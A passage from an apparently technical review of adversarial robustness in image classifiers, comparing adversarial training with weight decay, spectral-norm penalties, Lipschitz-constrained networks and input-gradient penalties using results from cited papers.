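Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a simpler version on ImageNet, training a network to align its class-score gradients with a map of the image's edges. This edge regularisation does not directly limit the size of the gradient. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about three-fifths of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. They take this result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

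One of their failed variants supports a narrower conclusion. It aligned only the absolute size of the gradient with the edges. Training succeeded and the gradients resembled the image, but their signs flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and the network was not robust. A map of gradient sizes can therefore look right to a person even when the network is fragile. The successful version also made the gradients smooth, which may account for much of its robustness.

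### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network are constrained so that its output can never change by more than its input does. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) combines this constraint with a loss from optimal transport. For two classes, the optimal transport plan pairs images of one class with images of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

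They proved that, for the function that minimises this loss, the gradient at an image points along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the same line leads to the nearest adversarial example, at a distance equal to the size of the output. If f(x) = 3, for instance, the closest image on the decision boundary is 3 away in L2. The worst attack therefore moves the image towards a real example of the other class, so following the gradient should produce meaningful changes.

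The trained networks largely behaved this way. On clothing and faces, the gradients showed what would have to change, such as a closed mouth opening. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues compared gradient maps with maps people had made of the parts of an image that matter for recognising it. Their networks' maps matched the human ones more closely than those of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match human maps. Their networks were less accurate, however, at 67% for one of the usual size and 70% for one twice as large, compared with 75% without the constraint. Images altered along the gradient were less convincing on ImageNet than on clothing and faces, perhaps because a transport plan is harder to define among 1,000 classes.

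The off-manifold argument suggests why a global limit could help. If the gradient's length is at most 1, any part that points off the manifold uses up length that could separate the classes. A gradient of (0.6, 0.8), with the first coordinate along the manifold, separates images 40% less than (1, 0) does. A loss that rewards large differences between classes should therefore turn the gradient towards the manifold. But the theorem depends on the transport loss as well as the constraint, and the unconstrained networks in the comparison also used different activation functions. The results show that a network can have readable gradients without training on attacked images, but they don't show that the Lipschitz limit is enough to produce them.

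### Evidence beyond gradients

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of images that a network classifies as examples of a concept. This set has far more dimensions than the corresponding set for people, and much of it looks like noise. In more robust networks, the set has fewer dimensions and random images lie further from it. This fits the idea that robustness removes sensitivity to directions that mean nothing to people, although a correlation cannot show whether robustness causes these differences or results from them.

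Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that use a face classifier to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. They compared 13 kinds of training, including nine privacy defences and two strengths of adversarial training. A formula based on clean and robust accuracy, fitted to only three of the defences, explained about 32% of the variation in successful reconstructions (pseudo-R²) under the usual tests. It explained 74% with attacks adapted to the defences and a more robust network used to evaluate the results.

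Recognisable information seems to accompany robustness across quite different training methods, as the third view predicts. However, the recognition rates depend strongly on which network is used to judge the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained classifier, an ordinary network recognised 43% of the reconstructed faces and an adversarially trained one recognised 90% of the same images. An adversarially trained judge may be more sensitive to the kind of features that adversarial training produces, so part of the improved fit could come from the judge.

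## Do weight decay and other parameter-norm penalties give robustness?

Weight decay requires the least computation of the explicit penalties, and many of the networks compared so far already use it. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network was trained with weight decay and still misclassified nearly every attacked image, so the usual amount is not enough. A larger amount might help more, since penalties on weights closely approximate adversarial training in linear models. In a deep network, however, the size of the weights doesn't reliably indicate how strongly the output reacts to the input.

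### Why small weights need not mean small sensitivity

Weight decay doesn't always favor robustness, even in a linear classifier. With 100 inputs, the weight vectors (1, 0, …, 0) and (0.1, …, 0.1) both have an L2 norm of 1, so they incur the same weight-decay penalty. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 for the first vector and 1.0 for the second. If spreading the weight over many weak inputs fits the data slightly better, training with weight decay will therefore end up with the second, more fragile vector. An L1 penalty would favor the first vector, because its L1 norm is 1 and the second's is 10.

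Scale causes a second problem. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input of a neuron by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ too. Multiplying every weight in a network of l layers by λ therefore gives

new f(x) = λˡ f(x)

Halving all the weights in a ten-layer network divides its class scores by 1,024. The same class still scores highest for every possible image, so the predictions and each image's distance to the decision boundary stay the same. The weight-decay term falls to a quarter and the gradients of the scores shrink 1,024-fold, but the same attacks succeed. Weight decay can therefore make a network more robust only by changing which function training finds.

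### How weight decay changes the function

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explained how this happens in a linear classifier. The score of an image is ‖w‖ × d(x), where d(x) is its signed distance from the boundary, so the norm of the weights sets the scale on which the loss measures distance. With ‖w‖ = 20, a correctly classified point 0.5 from the boundary has a logistic loss of only 0.00005, and moving the boundary further away gains almost nothing. Training then attends mostly to the points on the wrong side. With very small weights, the loss is close to a straight line for every point:

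loss ≈ ln 2 − ½‖w‖ y d(x)

Minimising it means maximising the average distance of all the training points from the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative.

The average distance from the images to the boundary is largest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the average images of the two classes. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ from that position multiplies the average distance by cos θ, so a tilt of 60° halves it. On pairs of handwritten digits, Tanay and Griffin found that weakening the penalty let the boundary tilt towards directions in which the images hardly vary. The tilted boundary fitted a few more training images but was close to all the others.

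Strong weight decay thus makes a linear classifier more robust but somewhat lowers its training accuracy. Tanay and Griffin extend the argument to networks by replacing ‖w‖ with the length of the score's gradient at each image, so they call weight decay a form of adversarial training. The argument is weaker for networks because weight decay controls those gradients only indirectly.

Batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use, loosens the link further. It rescales the input h of each neuron using its mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of images:

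h̃ = γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

Here γ and β are learned and c is a tiny constant. If the weights feeding the neuron grow tenfold, h, μ and σ also grow tenfold, so the result is the same apart from the effect of c. Weight decay can therefore shrink these weights without changing the function. It still affects training, because a gradient step changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one, but this effect is more like a change in the learning rate than a limit on sensitivity.

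Batch normalisation also seems to reduce robustness by itself. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, but accuracy under a weak L∞ attack was 35.7% with batch normalisation and 52.9% without it. Earlier work had found that vulnerability grows with the number of input pixels, and this relationship disappeared when Galloway and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with weight decay. Because they removed one and added the other at the same time, weight decay may explain only part of this result.

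### Small-norm networks that are provably fragile

Ordinary training already leans towards small weights. Once a ReLU network of a suitable kind fits its training data, continued gradient descent on the logistic loss, in the limit of tiny steps, turns its weights towards a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Weak weight decay leads to the same solutions, because it also favours small weights that fit the data. For a linear classifier, this solution is the most robust to L2 attacks, but that no longer holds once a single hidden layer is added.

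Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved it for two-layer ReLU networks on data with these properties:

- the inputs have d coordinates, and every training point has length √d
- the points are nearly at right angles, and their number m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two of them
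- each class contains at least a fixed share of the points

Some network fits such data and keeps its predictions under every L2 change up to a fixed fraction of √d. No network could do much better, because the points are at most 2√d apart. But at every stationary point, whatever the network's width, adding a single vector to the points in one class and subtracting it from those in the other flips every training prediction, and the vector's length is only on the order of √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d, this length stays bounded, while the change that the robust network can tolerate grows in proportion to √d.

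Their simplest example shows what goes wrong. There are d training points, and point i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Half are positive and half negative. Each of two networks has one neuron per point and adds or subtracts its output according to the point's label:

- in the robust network, neuron i outputs ReLU(2xᵢ/√d − 1)
- in the small-weight network, neuron i outputs ReLU(xᵢ/√d)

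Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training point. The second network's incoming weights are half as large and it needs no biases, so its weight-decay penalty is lower.

With d = 10,000, every training point has length 100. In the robust network, each point activates its own neuron and leaves the rest well below their thresholds, so flipping a prediction takes a change of length 50. In the small-weight network, all the other neurons sit exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates belonging to the opposite class raises each corresponding neuron by only 0.0004, but together these increases move the output from +1 to −1. The whole change has length 2.8, and dense mixtures are similarly vulnerable.

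This first theorem covers only training points, and it limits how many there can be. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new points and much larger datasets. The data form k clusters, each with a single label and a centre of length √d. The centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and the noise within a cluster has a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. With at least k ln²(d) training points, every stationary-point network classifies almost all new points correctly, but a vector of length √(d/k), up to a constant factor, flips nearly all of those predictions. Another network classifies just as well and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

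If the cluster centres point in random directions, k can be roughly √d. Multiplying the number of inputs, d, by 100 then makes the perturbation length that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand ten times larger, but the length sufficient to change the small-norm network's classification only about three times larger.

Both theorems concern two-layer networks that fit all their training data. They don't cover weight decay strong enough to prevent a network from fitting some training points, which is where Tanay and Griffin found a benefit. The theorems do show that the smallest weights that fit the data don't always give a robust network. They also suggest that a little weight decay can't help much in such cases, because training tends toward the same solutions without it.

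### Early tests on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 0.25 cut a network's error under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. With an L1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network stayed above 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

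Their explanation is that the penalty overestimates what an attacker can do. It assumes a separate worst-case change to each of the ten digits' scores, but a single perturbation can't align with the weights of every class at once. Further layers make the overestimate worse. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment provides limited evidence because they don't report the penalised networks' accuracy under attack and describe few settings.

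Tanay and Griffin also tried L2 weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Fooling the network then took larger changes to the image, and those changes looked more meaningful to people. They showed this on ten example digits but did not report robust accuracy. In their experience, weight decay helps less as networks become more non-linear.

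### The case for weight decay

The strongest defence of weight decay is Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, which judges it superior to adversarial training. The argument starts from the linear classifier. Weight decay changes the scale of the loss, as above, while adversarial training under L2 shifts every point towards the wrong side:

loss = ℓ(‖w‖ × (y d(x) − ε))

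If ε is larger than the typical distance to the boundary, the shift puts nearly all the data on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Too much weight decay only makes the model underfit. Galloway and colleagues add that nobody can foresee every attack, so a method should be judged on attacks it was not designed for.

The test used a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens and an attack with an L∞ radius of 0.25. The figures for ordinary training come from Goodfellow and colleagues.

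| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 1% |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the difference between the average digits | 96% | 41% |
| L2 weight decay, random start | 96% | 36% |
| L1 penalty, same coefficient, random start | 96% | 57% |
| L1 penalty, about ten times stronger | not reported | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 71% |

Weight decay makes a large difference to robustness here, but adversarial training is much more robust than L2 weight decay at the same clean accuracy. Only the very strong L1 penalty does better than adversarial training. The linear formula predicts this, because an L∞ attack lowers the margin in proportion to the L1 norm of the weights.

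Galloway and colleagues object that testing against a single attack is not enough. Their second attack picks the few pixels where the classifier's weights are most extreme and sets them to full brightness. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the adversarially trained classifier to guessing, while the one with L2 weight decay was fairly robust to both attacks. But a classifier with a strong L1 penalty was also vulnerable to the second attack, because the penalty, like adversarial training, concentrates the weight on a few pixels. The weakness therefore seems to come from preparing for L∞ changes, by whichever method, rather than from training on attacked images.

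### What the result depends on

The paper's deep-network evidence is harder to interpret because it mainly compares a small network with a large one. Galloway and colleagues compared a four-layer network, without biases or batch normalisation, with the adversarially trained Wide ResNet that Mądry's group had released for CIFAR-10. The four-layer network had 0.4% as many parameters. It appears to have been trained with both PGD examples and weight decay, since the paper presents it as a combination of the two. The Wide ResNet was also trained with both. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, cite the Mądry group's code as an example of adversarial training that includes weight decay.

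The comparison of the small network with and without weight decay comes closest to testing weight decay itself. At radii below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points. Above that radius, the network without it did better, though accuracy had already dropped to about 15%. Weight decay usefully supplemented adversarial training here, but the experiment doesn't show that it could replace adversarial training.

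Against the Wide ResNet, the outcome depends on the attack:

- Under L∞ attack, the large network was more accurate up to a radius of 40/255, five times the standard one. By then the small network was close to guessing.
- When random pixel values swapped places, the small network led once the swaps affected more than about 11% of them. At 26% it scored 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the large network.
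- An attack that sets a few influential pixel values to their maximum, limited to 1% of the values, succeeded 20% of the time against the small network and 33% against the large one on ten images. On 100 images the figures were 26.9% and 28.4%.

The small network does clearly better only on the random swaps, which are closer to image corruption than to a worst-case attack. This result shows that robustness within an L∞ radius need not carry over to other kinds of change, but attributing the difference to weight decay would require comparing networks of the same size.

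### Weight decay without adversarial training

There is some indirect evidence in favour of weight decay in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024).

The 2024 paper measures the density of boundaries between a network's linear regions near the data. In a two-layer network trained on digits, this density dropped late in training, and it dropped earlier with stronger weight decay. Robustness also tends to improve late in training. Roth and colleagues saw adversarial training enlarge the regions around test images, so weight decay and adversarial training may have something in common. But this kind of correlation doesn't show that weight decay caused any robustness.

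In a more direct test, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with a range of weight-decay strengths, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Weight decay alone gave no robustness at any strength they tried. It also hardly changed the sparsity of the input gradients (how concentrated they are in a few pixel values), whereas L∞ adversarial training made them clearly sparser.

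A standard ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which could explain why weight decay did so little. But Lunk and colleagues found that weight decay also had little effect on gradient sparsity in two-layer networks without batch normalisation, trained to tell frogs from ships. On a scale from 0 (all values equally large) to 1 (a single non-zero value), sparsity was about 0.12 with or without weight decay and 0.20 with adversarial training. They tried only a small amount of weight decay in these networks, so evidence is still missing for deep networks with strong weight decay and no batch normalisation.

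Adversarial training does not always make gradients sparser either. When Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against L2 attacks, robustness rose but gradient sparsity did not, and at larger attack radii sparsity fell.

Their theory accounts for this difference. It covers two-layer networks trained with weight decay and a close variant of adversarial training, as the data and the width grow and both the radius and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Among the classifiers that are equally accurate on the whole distribution, training then picks one that minimises

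average of ‖∇f(x)‖∗ + α × (the smallest weight-decay cost of any network that computes f)

where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack and α is the ratio of weight decay to radius. The first term comes from the attack and the second from weight decay. For a linear classifier under L∞ attack, the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. The vectors (1, 0, …, 0) and (0.1, …, 0.1) then cost 1 + α and 10 + α, and however large α becomes, only the term from the attack tells them apart.

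## Do spectral-norm penalties and Lipschitz constraints give the same result?

Weight decay limits the size of a network's weights, which is only loosely related to how strongly its layers stretch their inputs. A spectral-norm penalty discourages this stretching directly, and a Lipschitz constraint puts a hard limit on it for the whole network. The early penalties added only modest robustness. Constrained networks are much more robust and come with a guarantee that adversarial training can't give, but adversarial training still does better in the available comparison at equal perturbation norm and radius.

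### One singular value per layer

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add this term to the loss:

(λ/2) × the sum over all layers of σ(W)²

Here σ(W) is the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay penalises the squares of all the singular values. If a layer has singular values 3, 1 and 1, weight decay shrinks all three in proportion, while the spectral penalty reduces only the 3. Yoshida and Miyato argue that the layer therefore loses less information about its input than under weight decay.

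Here, power iteration runs on each weight matrix, not on the Jacobian at each image, and finds σ(W) with little compute. The weights barely change between updates, so Yoshida and Miyato reuse the direction v from the previous update and run only one iteration. If v has length 1 and u is Wv scaled to length 1, the penalty adds λσuvᵀ to the gradient of W. The calculation uses no images, so it takes far less compute than an attack, but it also doesn't account for which directions matter for the data.

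The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the odd layers of a ten-layer ReLU network double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the bound is 1,024. But the doubling and halving cancel within each pair of layers, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A spectral penalty would penalize this network heavily, even though a change in its input never produces a larger change in its output.

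In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives tighter bounds, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

### The early penalties

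Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new images and did not report accuracy under attack. For one network trained on CIFAR-100 with large batches, test accuracy was 69.7% with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay, 64.9% with one-step adversarial training and 63.9% with ordinary training. With small batches, weight decay gave slightly higher accuracy than the spectral penalty.

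In the ordinary network, a few singular values of the weights were much larger than the rest. Weight decay and adversarial training lowered the values but left them uneven, whereas the spectral penalty made them nearly equal. Adversarial training and the spectral penalty therefore reduce sensitivity in different ways, at least in this network.

*Parseval Networks* goes further and pushes every singular value towards 1, which makes the weight matrices nearly orthogonal. The penalty is (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖². After each ordinary training step, one step on this penalty changes a singular value s to

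s + βs(1 − s²)

so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. Residual layers, which normally add their input to their output, take a weighted average of the two instead, because a sum could double the effect of a change.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step L∞ attack. Attack size is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image.

| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
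|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial, one step | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

The Parseval network leads under the smallest attack but is 16 percentage points behind adversarial training under the largest. The paper attributes this to the constraint protecting against small changes to each image, while adversarial training helps against larger ones. In simpler, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the Parseval method matched adversarial training.

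These figures probably overstate the robustness of every method. The largest attack corresponds to only about 3/255 for pixel values near 0.5, and it cannot have been strong if an ordinary network kept 67% accuracy. Qin and colleagues also found that one-step adversarial training can produce networks that resist one-step attacks but fail against PGD. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Parseval networks, since their constraint limits sensitivity in L2 and the attack uses L∞.

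### What ReLU networks lose under a norm limit

The usual activation function, ReLU, makes a strict norm limit more restrictive than it needs to be. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1), so each has spectral norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2. If both norms must be at most 1, the largest multiple of |x| that a network with one hidden layer can compute is |x|/2.

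The loss arises because each neuron is active on only one side of zero. To keep the full slope on the right, all of the first layer's allowance must go to neurons that are active there, leaving none for the left. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on such networks and credit Anil and colleagues with the general result that no stack of norm-bounded ReLU layers can represent the absolute value function at full slope. A spectral limit on a ReLU network therefore rules out some functions whose sensitivity is within the limit.

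Anil and colleagues addressed this with GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. A two-layer GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly with both layers at norm 1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the larger entry first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller entry from the larger and divides by √2.

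Residual connections also solve the problem. The layer x + 2ReLU(−x) leaves positive inputs unchanged and flips the sign of negative ones, so it too computes |x|. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant on a bounded region. It is still unknown whether this holds for functions with several outputs.

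### From penalties to constraints

A penalty competes with the classification loss, so the spectral norms settle wherever the two balance. A constraint holds for every setting of the weights. Brau and colleagues describe two main ways to impose one:

- **Parameterisation** computes each weight matrix from freely adjustable numbers by a formula that always satisfies the limit. For a 2 × 2 matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is a rotation whatever values training gives θ.
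- **Manifold optimisation** starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the update rule so that every step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

The Parseval penalty lies between a spectral-norm penalty and a Lipschitz constraint. Minimizing it to convergence after every update would make the weight matrices exactly orthogonal, but that would take too much computation, so in practice they are only approximately orthogonal.

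Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the robustness guarantee. Brau and colleagues report that flaws in one published implementation let a network certify 98.4% of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them.

### The certificate

If a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L in L2, one run of the network on an image gives a radius within which no attack can change the prediction:

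certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The factor √2 accounts for an attack that lowers the highest score and raises the second at the same time. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A large gap between scores doesn't guarantee a radius unless L is known. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to close an ordinary network's gap of 10.2, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

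Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. The certificate is pessimistic partly because it assumes that an attacker can produce any change of length Lε in the scores. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that only some of those changes are reachable from a given image.

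### Why the loss sets the trade-off

A Lipschitz limit alone does not make a classifier robust or prevent it from being accurate. For any two-class network, let f(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x changes f(x) by at most the distance moved, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The sign of f gives the same predictions as the original network. Every two-class network, fragile or adversarially trained, therefore has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with the same robustness.

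The Lipschitz limit matters because it restricts how large the scores can grow, and so sets the scale of the loss, as weight decay does in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. If a 1-Lipschitz network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1, the logistic loss is 0.31, and training can still reduce it by moving the boundary further from the image. Multiplying the network's scores by 32, which a limit of L = 32 allows, raises the margin to 32 and leaves practically no loss on that image.

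Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write this as a choice of temperature. Their training loss is

cross-entropy of softmax((scores − ξ × correct label) / τ)

where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by the temperature τ is the same as giving it a limit of 1/τ. The offset ξ handicaps the correct class during training, so the network has to win by a larger margin. Changing the temperature after training has no effect on robustness, since the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor.

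LiST sets the limit L automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T at which the network's probabilities best fit a held-out set of images, then divides L by T, so an overconfident network gets a tighter limit and an underconfident one gets a looser one. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from very different starting values.

Chiron and colleagues compared fixed limits, LiST and PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using versions of ResNet-18. All radii in the table are in L2.

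| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |

Among the fixed limits shown, robustness is highest at L = 4. A tighter limit lowers clean accuracy so much that robust accuracy falls too. The certificate can be very loose. At L = 128, it covers under 1% of images at radius 0.14, although about a third withstand AutoAttack at a radius more than three times as large. This network is far less sensitive around most images than its global limit allows.

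### Adversarial training at the same norm and radius

LiST with no offset and adversarial training have nearly the same clean accuracy, 86.6% and 87.0%, but their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are 43.3% and 61.9%. With an offset of 3, LiST reaches 53.0%, about 9 points below adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. All the Lipschitz limits greatly improve robustness over ordinary training, so limiting sensitivity everywhere yields real robustness, but less than adversarial training does.

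The constrained and adversarially trained networks differ in more than the constraint. The constrained networks also use orthogonal convolutions, GroupSort in place of ReLU, and a layer that only centres its inputs in place of batch normalisation. They trained for about 2,200 passes through the data, compared with 200 for adversarial training. The distance argument suggests that the Lipschitz limit itself doesn't cause the gap, at least with two classes, because some function within the limit would be just as robust as the adversarially trained network. The gap may come from the restricted layers or from a loss that finds a worse boundary.

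Adversarially training the constrained networks would help to separate these explanations. *Parseval Networks* did this with its weaker, approximate constraint, and accuracy under the largest attack rose from 69.1% to 84.5%. The constraint alone was evidently not a substitute for adversarial training, though the attack took only one step, which limits how much we can conclude from this result.

### Scaling up

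Certified accuracy has improved greatly with larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, trained by manifold optimisation, which multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation at every update. A short series approximates the rotation, and a correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it shifts the image and at most flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

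The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first row is for an orthogonal network from 2021, and the last is for a network trained with additional images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

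On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version reaches 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. A separate version trained for radius 1 reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier, much smaller network. Clean accuracy is still well below the roughly 75% to 85% that ordinary ImageNet networks reach.

Extra data helps Lipschitz networks, as it helps adversarial training. Without extra data, making LipNeXt larger on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, which also occurs in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

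Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so LipNeXt can't be compared directly with adversarial training. If LipNeXt's certified accuracy exceeded an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at the same radius, LipNeXt would definitely be more robust. A lower certified accuracy, even at the same radius, would not show which network is more robust.

Architecture also makes a fair comparison harder. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The Swin transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared would need a different design to be Lipschitz-constrained.

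### What these networks learn

*Parseval Networks* makes a rare direct comparison of representations, using fully connected CIFAR-10 networks in which the Parseval method matched adversarial training under the one-step attack. In the adversarially trained network, 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations lay in about 8 of the 2,048 dimensions, or 0.4%. The same share of the variation lay in 0.5% of the dimensions without adversarial training, and in 56%, or more than 1,100 dimensions, in the Parseval network.

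The networks were therefore similarly robust, as far as a one-step attack can measure, but had very different representations. This is some evidence that robustness alone does not determine a network's features. But the number of dimensions does not show which patterns a network uses, and the difference may come from orthogonality rather than low sensitivity. A matrix whose singular values are all close to 1 can't flatten any direction, whereas a network that shrank most directions to zero could have an equally small Lipschitz constant and use very few dimensions.

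The other evidence is mostly about gradients. Serrurier and colleagues found readable gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, but they trained those networks with a special transport loss. Chiron and colleagues note that changing the Lipschitz limit changes the learned features, but they measured only accuracy, calibration and robustness. Hu and colleagues measured only clean and certified accuracy. Neither group tested how well the representation transfers to new tasks, whether the network relies on shape or texture, or what inverting the representation shows.

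Lipschitz constraints may affect features differently from adversarial training. An orthogonal layer keeps all the information in its input, including fragile patterns, and limits only how strongly they can affect the scores. On the feature-selection view, adversarial training makes a network stop relying on such patterns. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with a Lipschitz-constrained source network would test whether its final representation still depends on fragile patterns.

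## How close do input-gradient penalties come?

Like a Lipschitz constraint, an input-gradient penalty needs no attack, but it acts only at the training images. For years, networks trained with this penalty were clearly less robust than adversarially trained ones. In 2024, with a modern architecture, the gap on ImageNet shrank to less than 5 percentage points at the standard radius.

### Computing the penalty

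An input-gradient penalty adds λ times the norm of the input gradient to the training loss. The matching norm is L1 for L∞ attacks and L2 for L2 attacks. Some versions square the norm.

Reducing the penalty requires calculating how each weight affects the input gradient. Double backpropagation does this in two backward passes. The first runs from the loss to the pixels and gives the input gradient. The second runs back through that whole calculation to the weights. For example, a model with a single weight w, prediction wx and loss ½(wx − y)² has the input gradient w(wx − y). With w = 2 and x = y = 1, the gradient is 2 and the penalty, which is the gradient squared, is 4. The second pass gives 12 as the derivative of the penalty with respect to w, so the update reduces w.

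In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while one-step adversarial training roughly tripled it.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the second pass with a finite difference:

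‖∇x loss(x)‖² ≈ [(loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h]²

Here d is the input gradient scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. Training computes d first and then treats it as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

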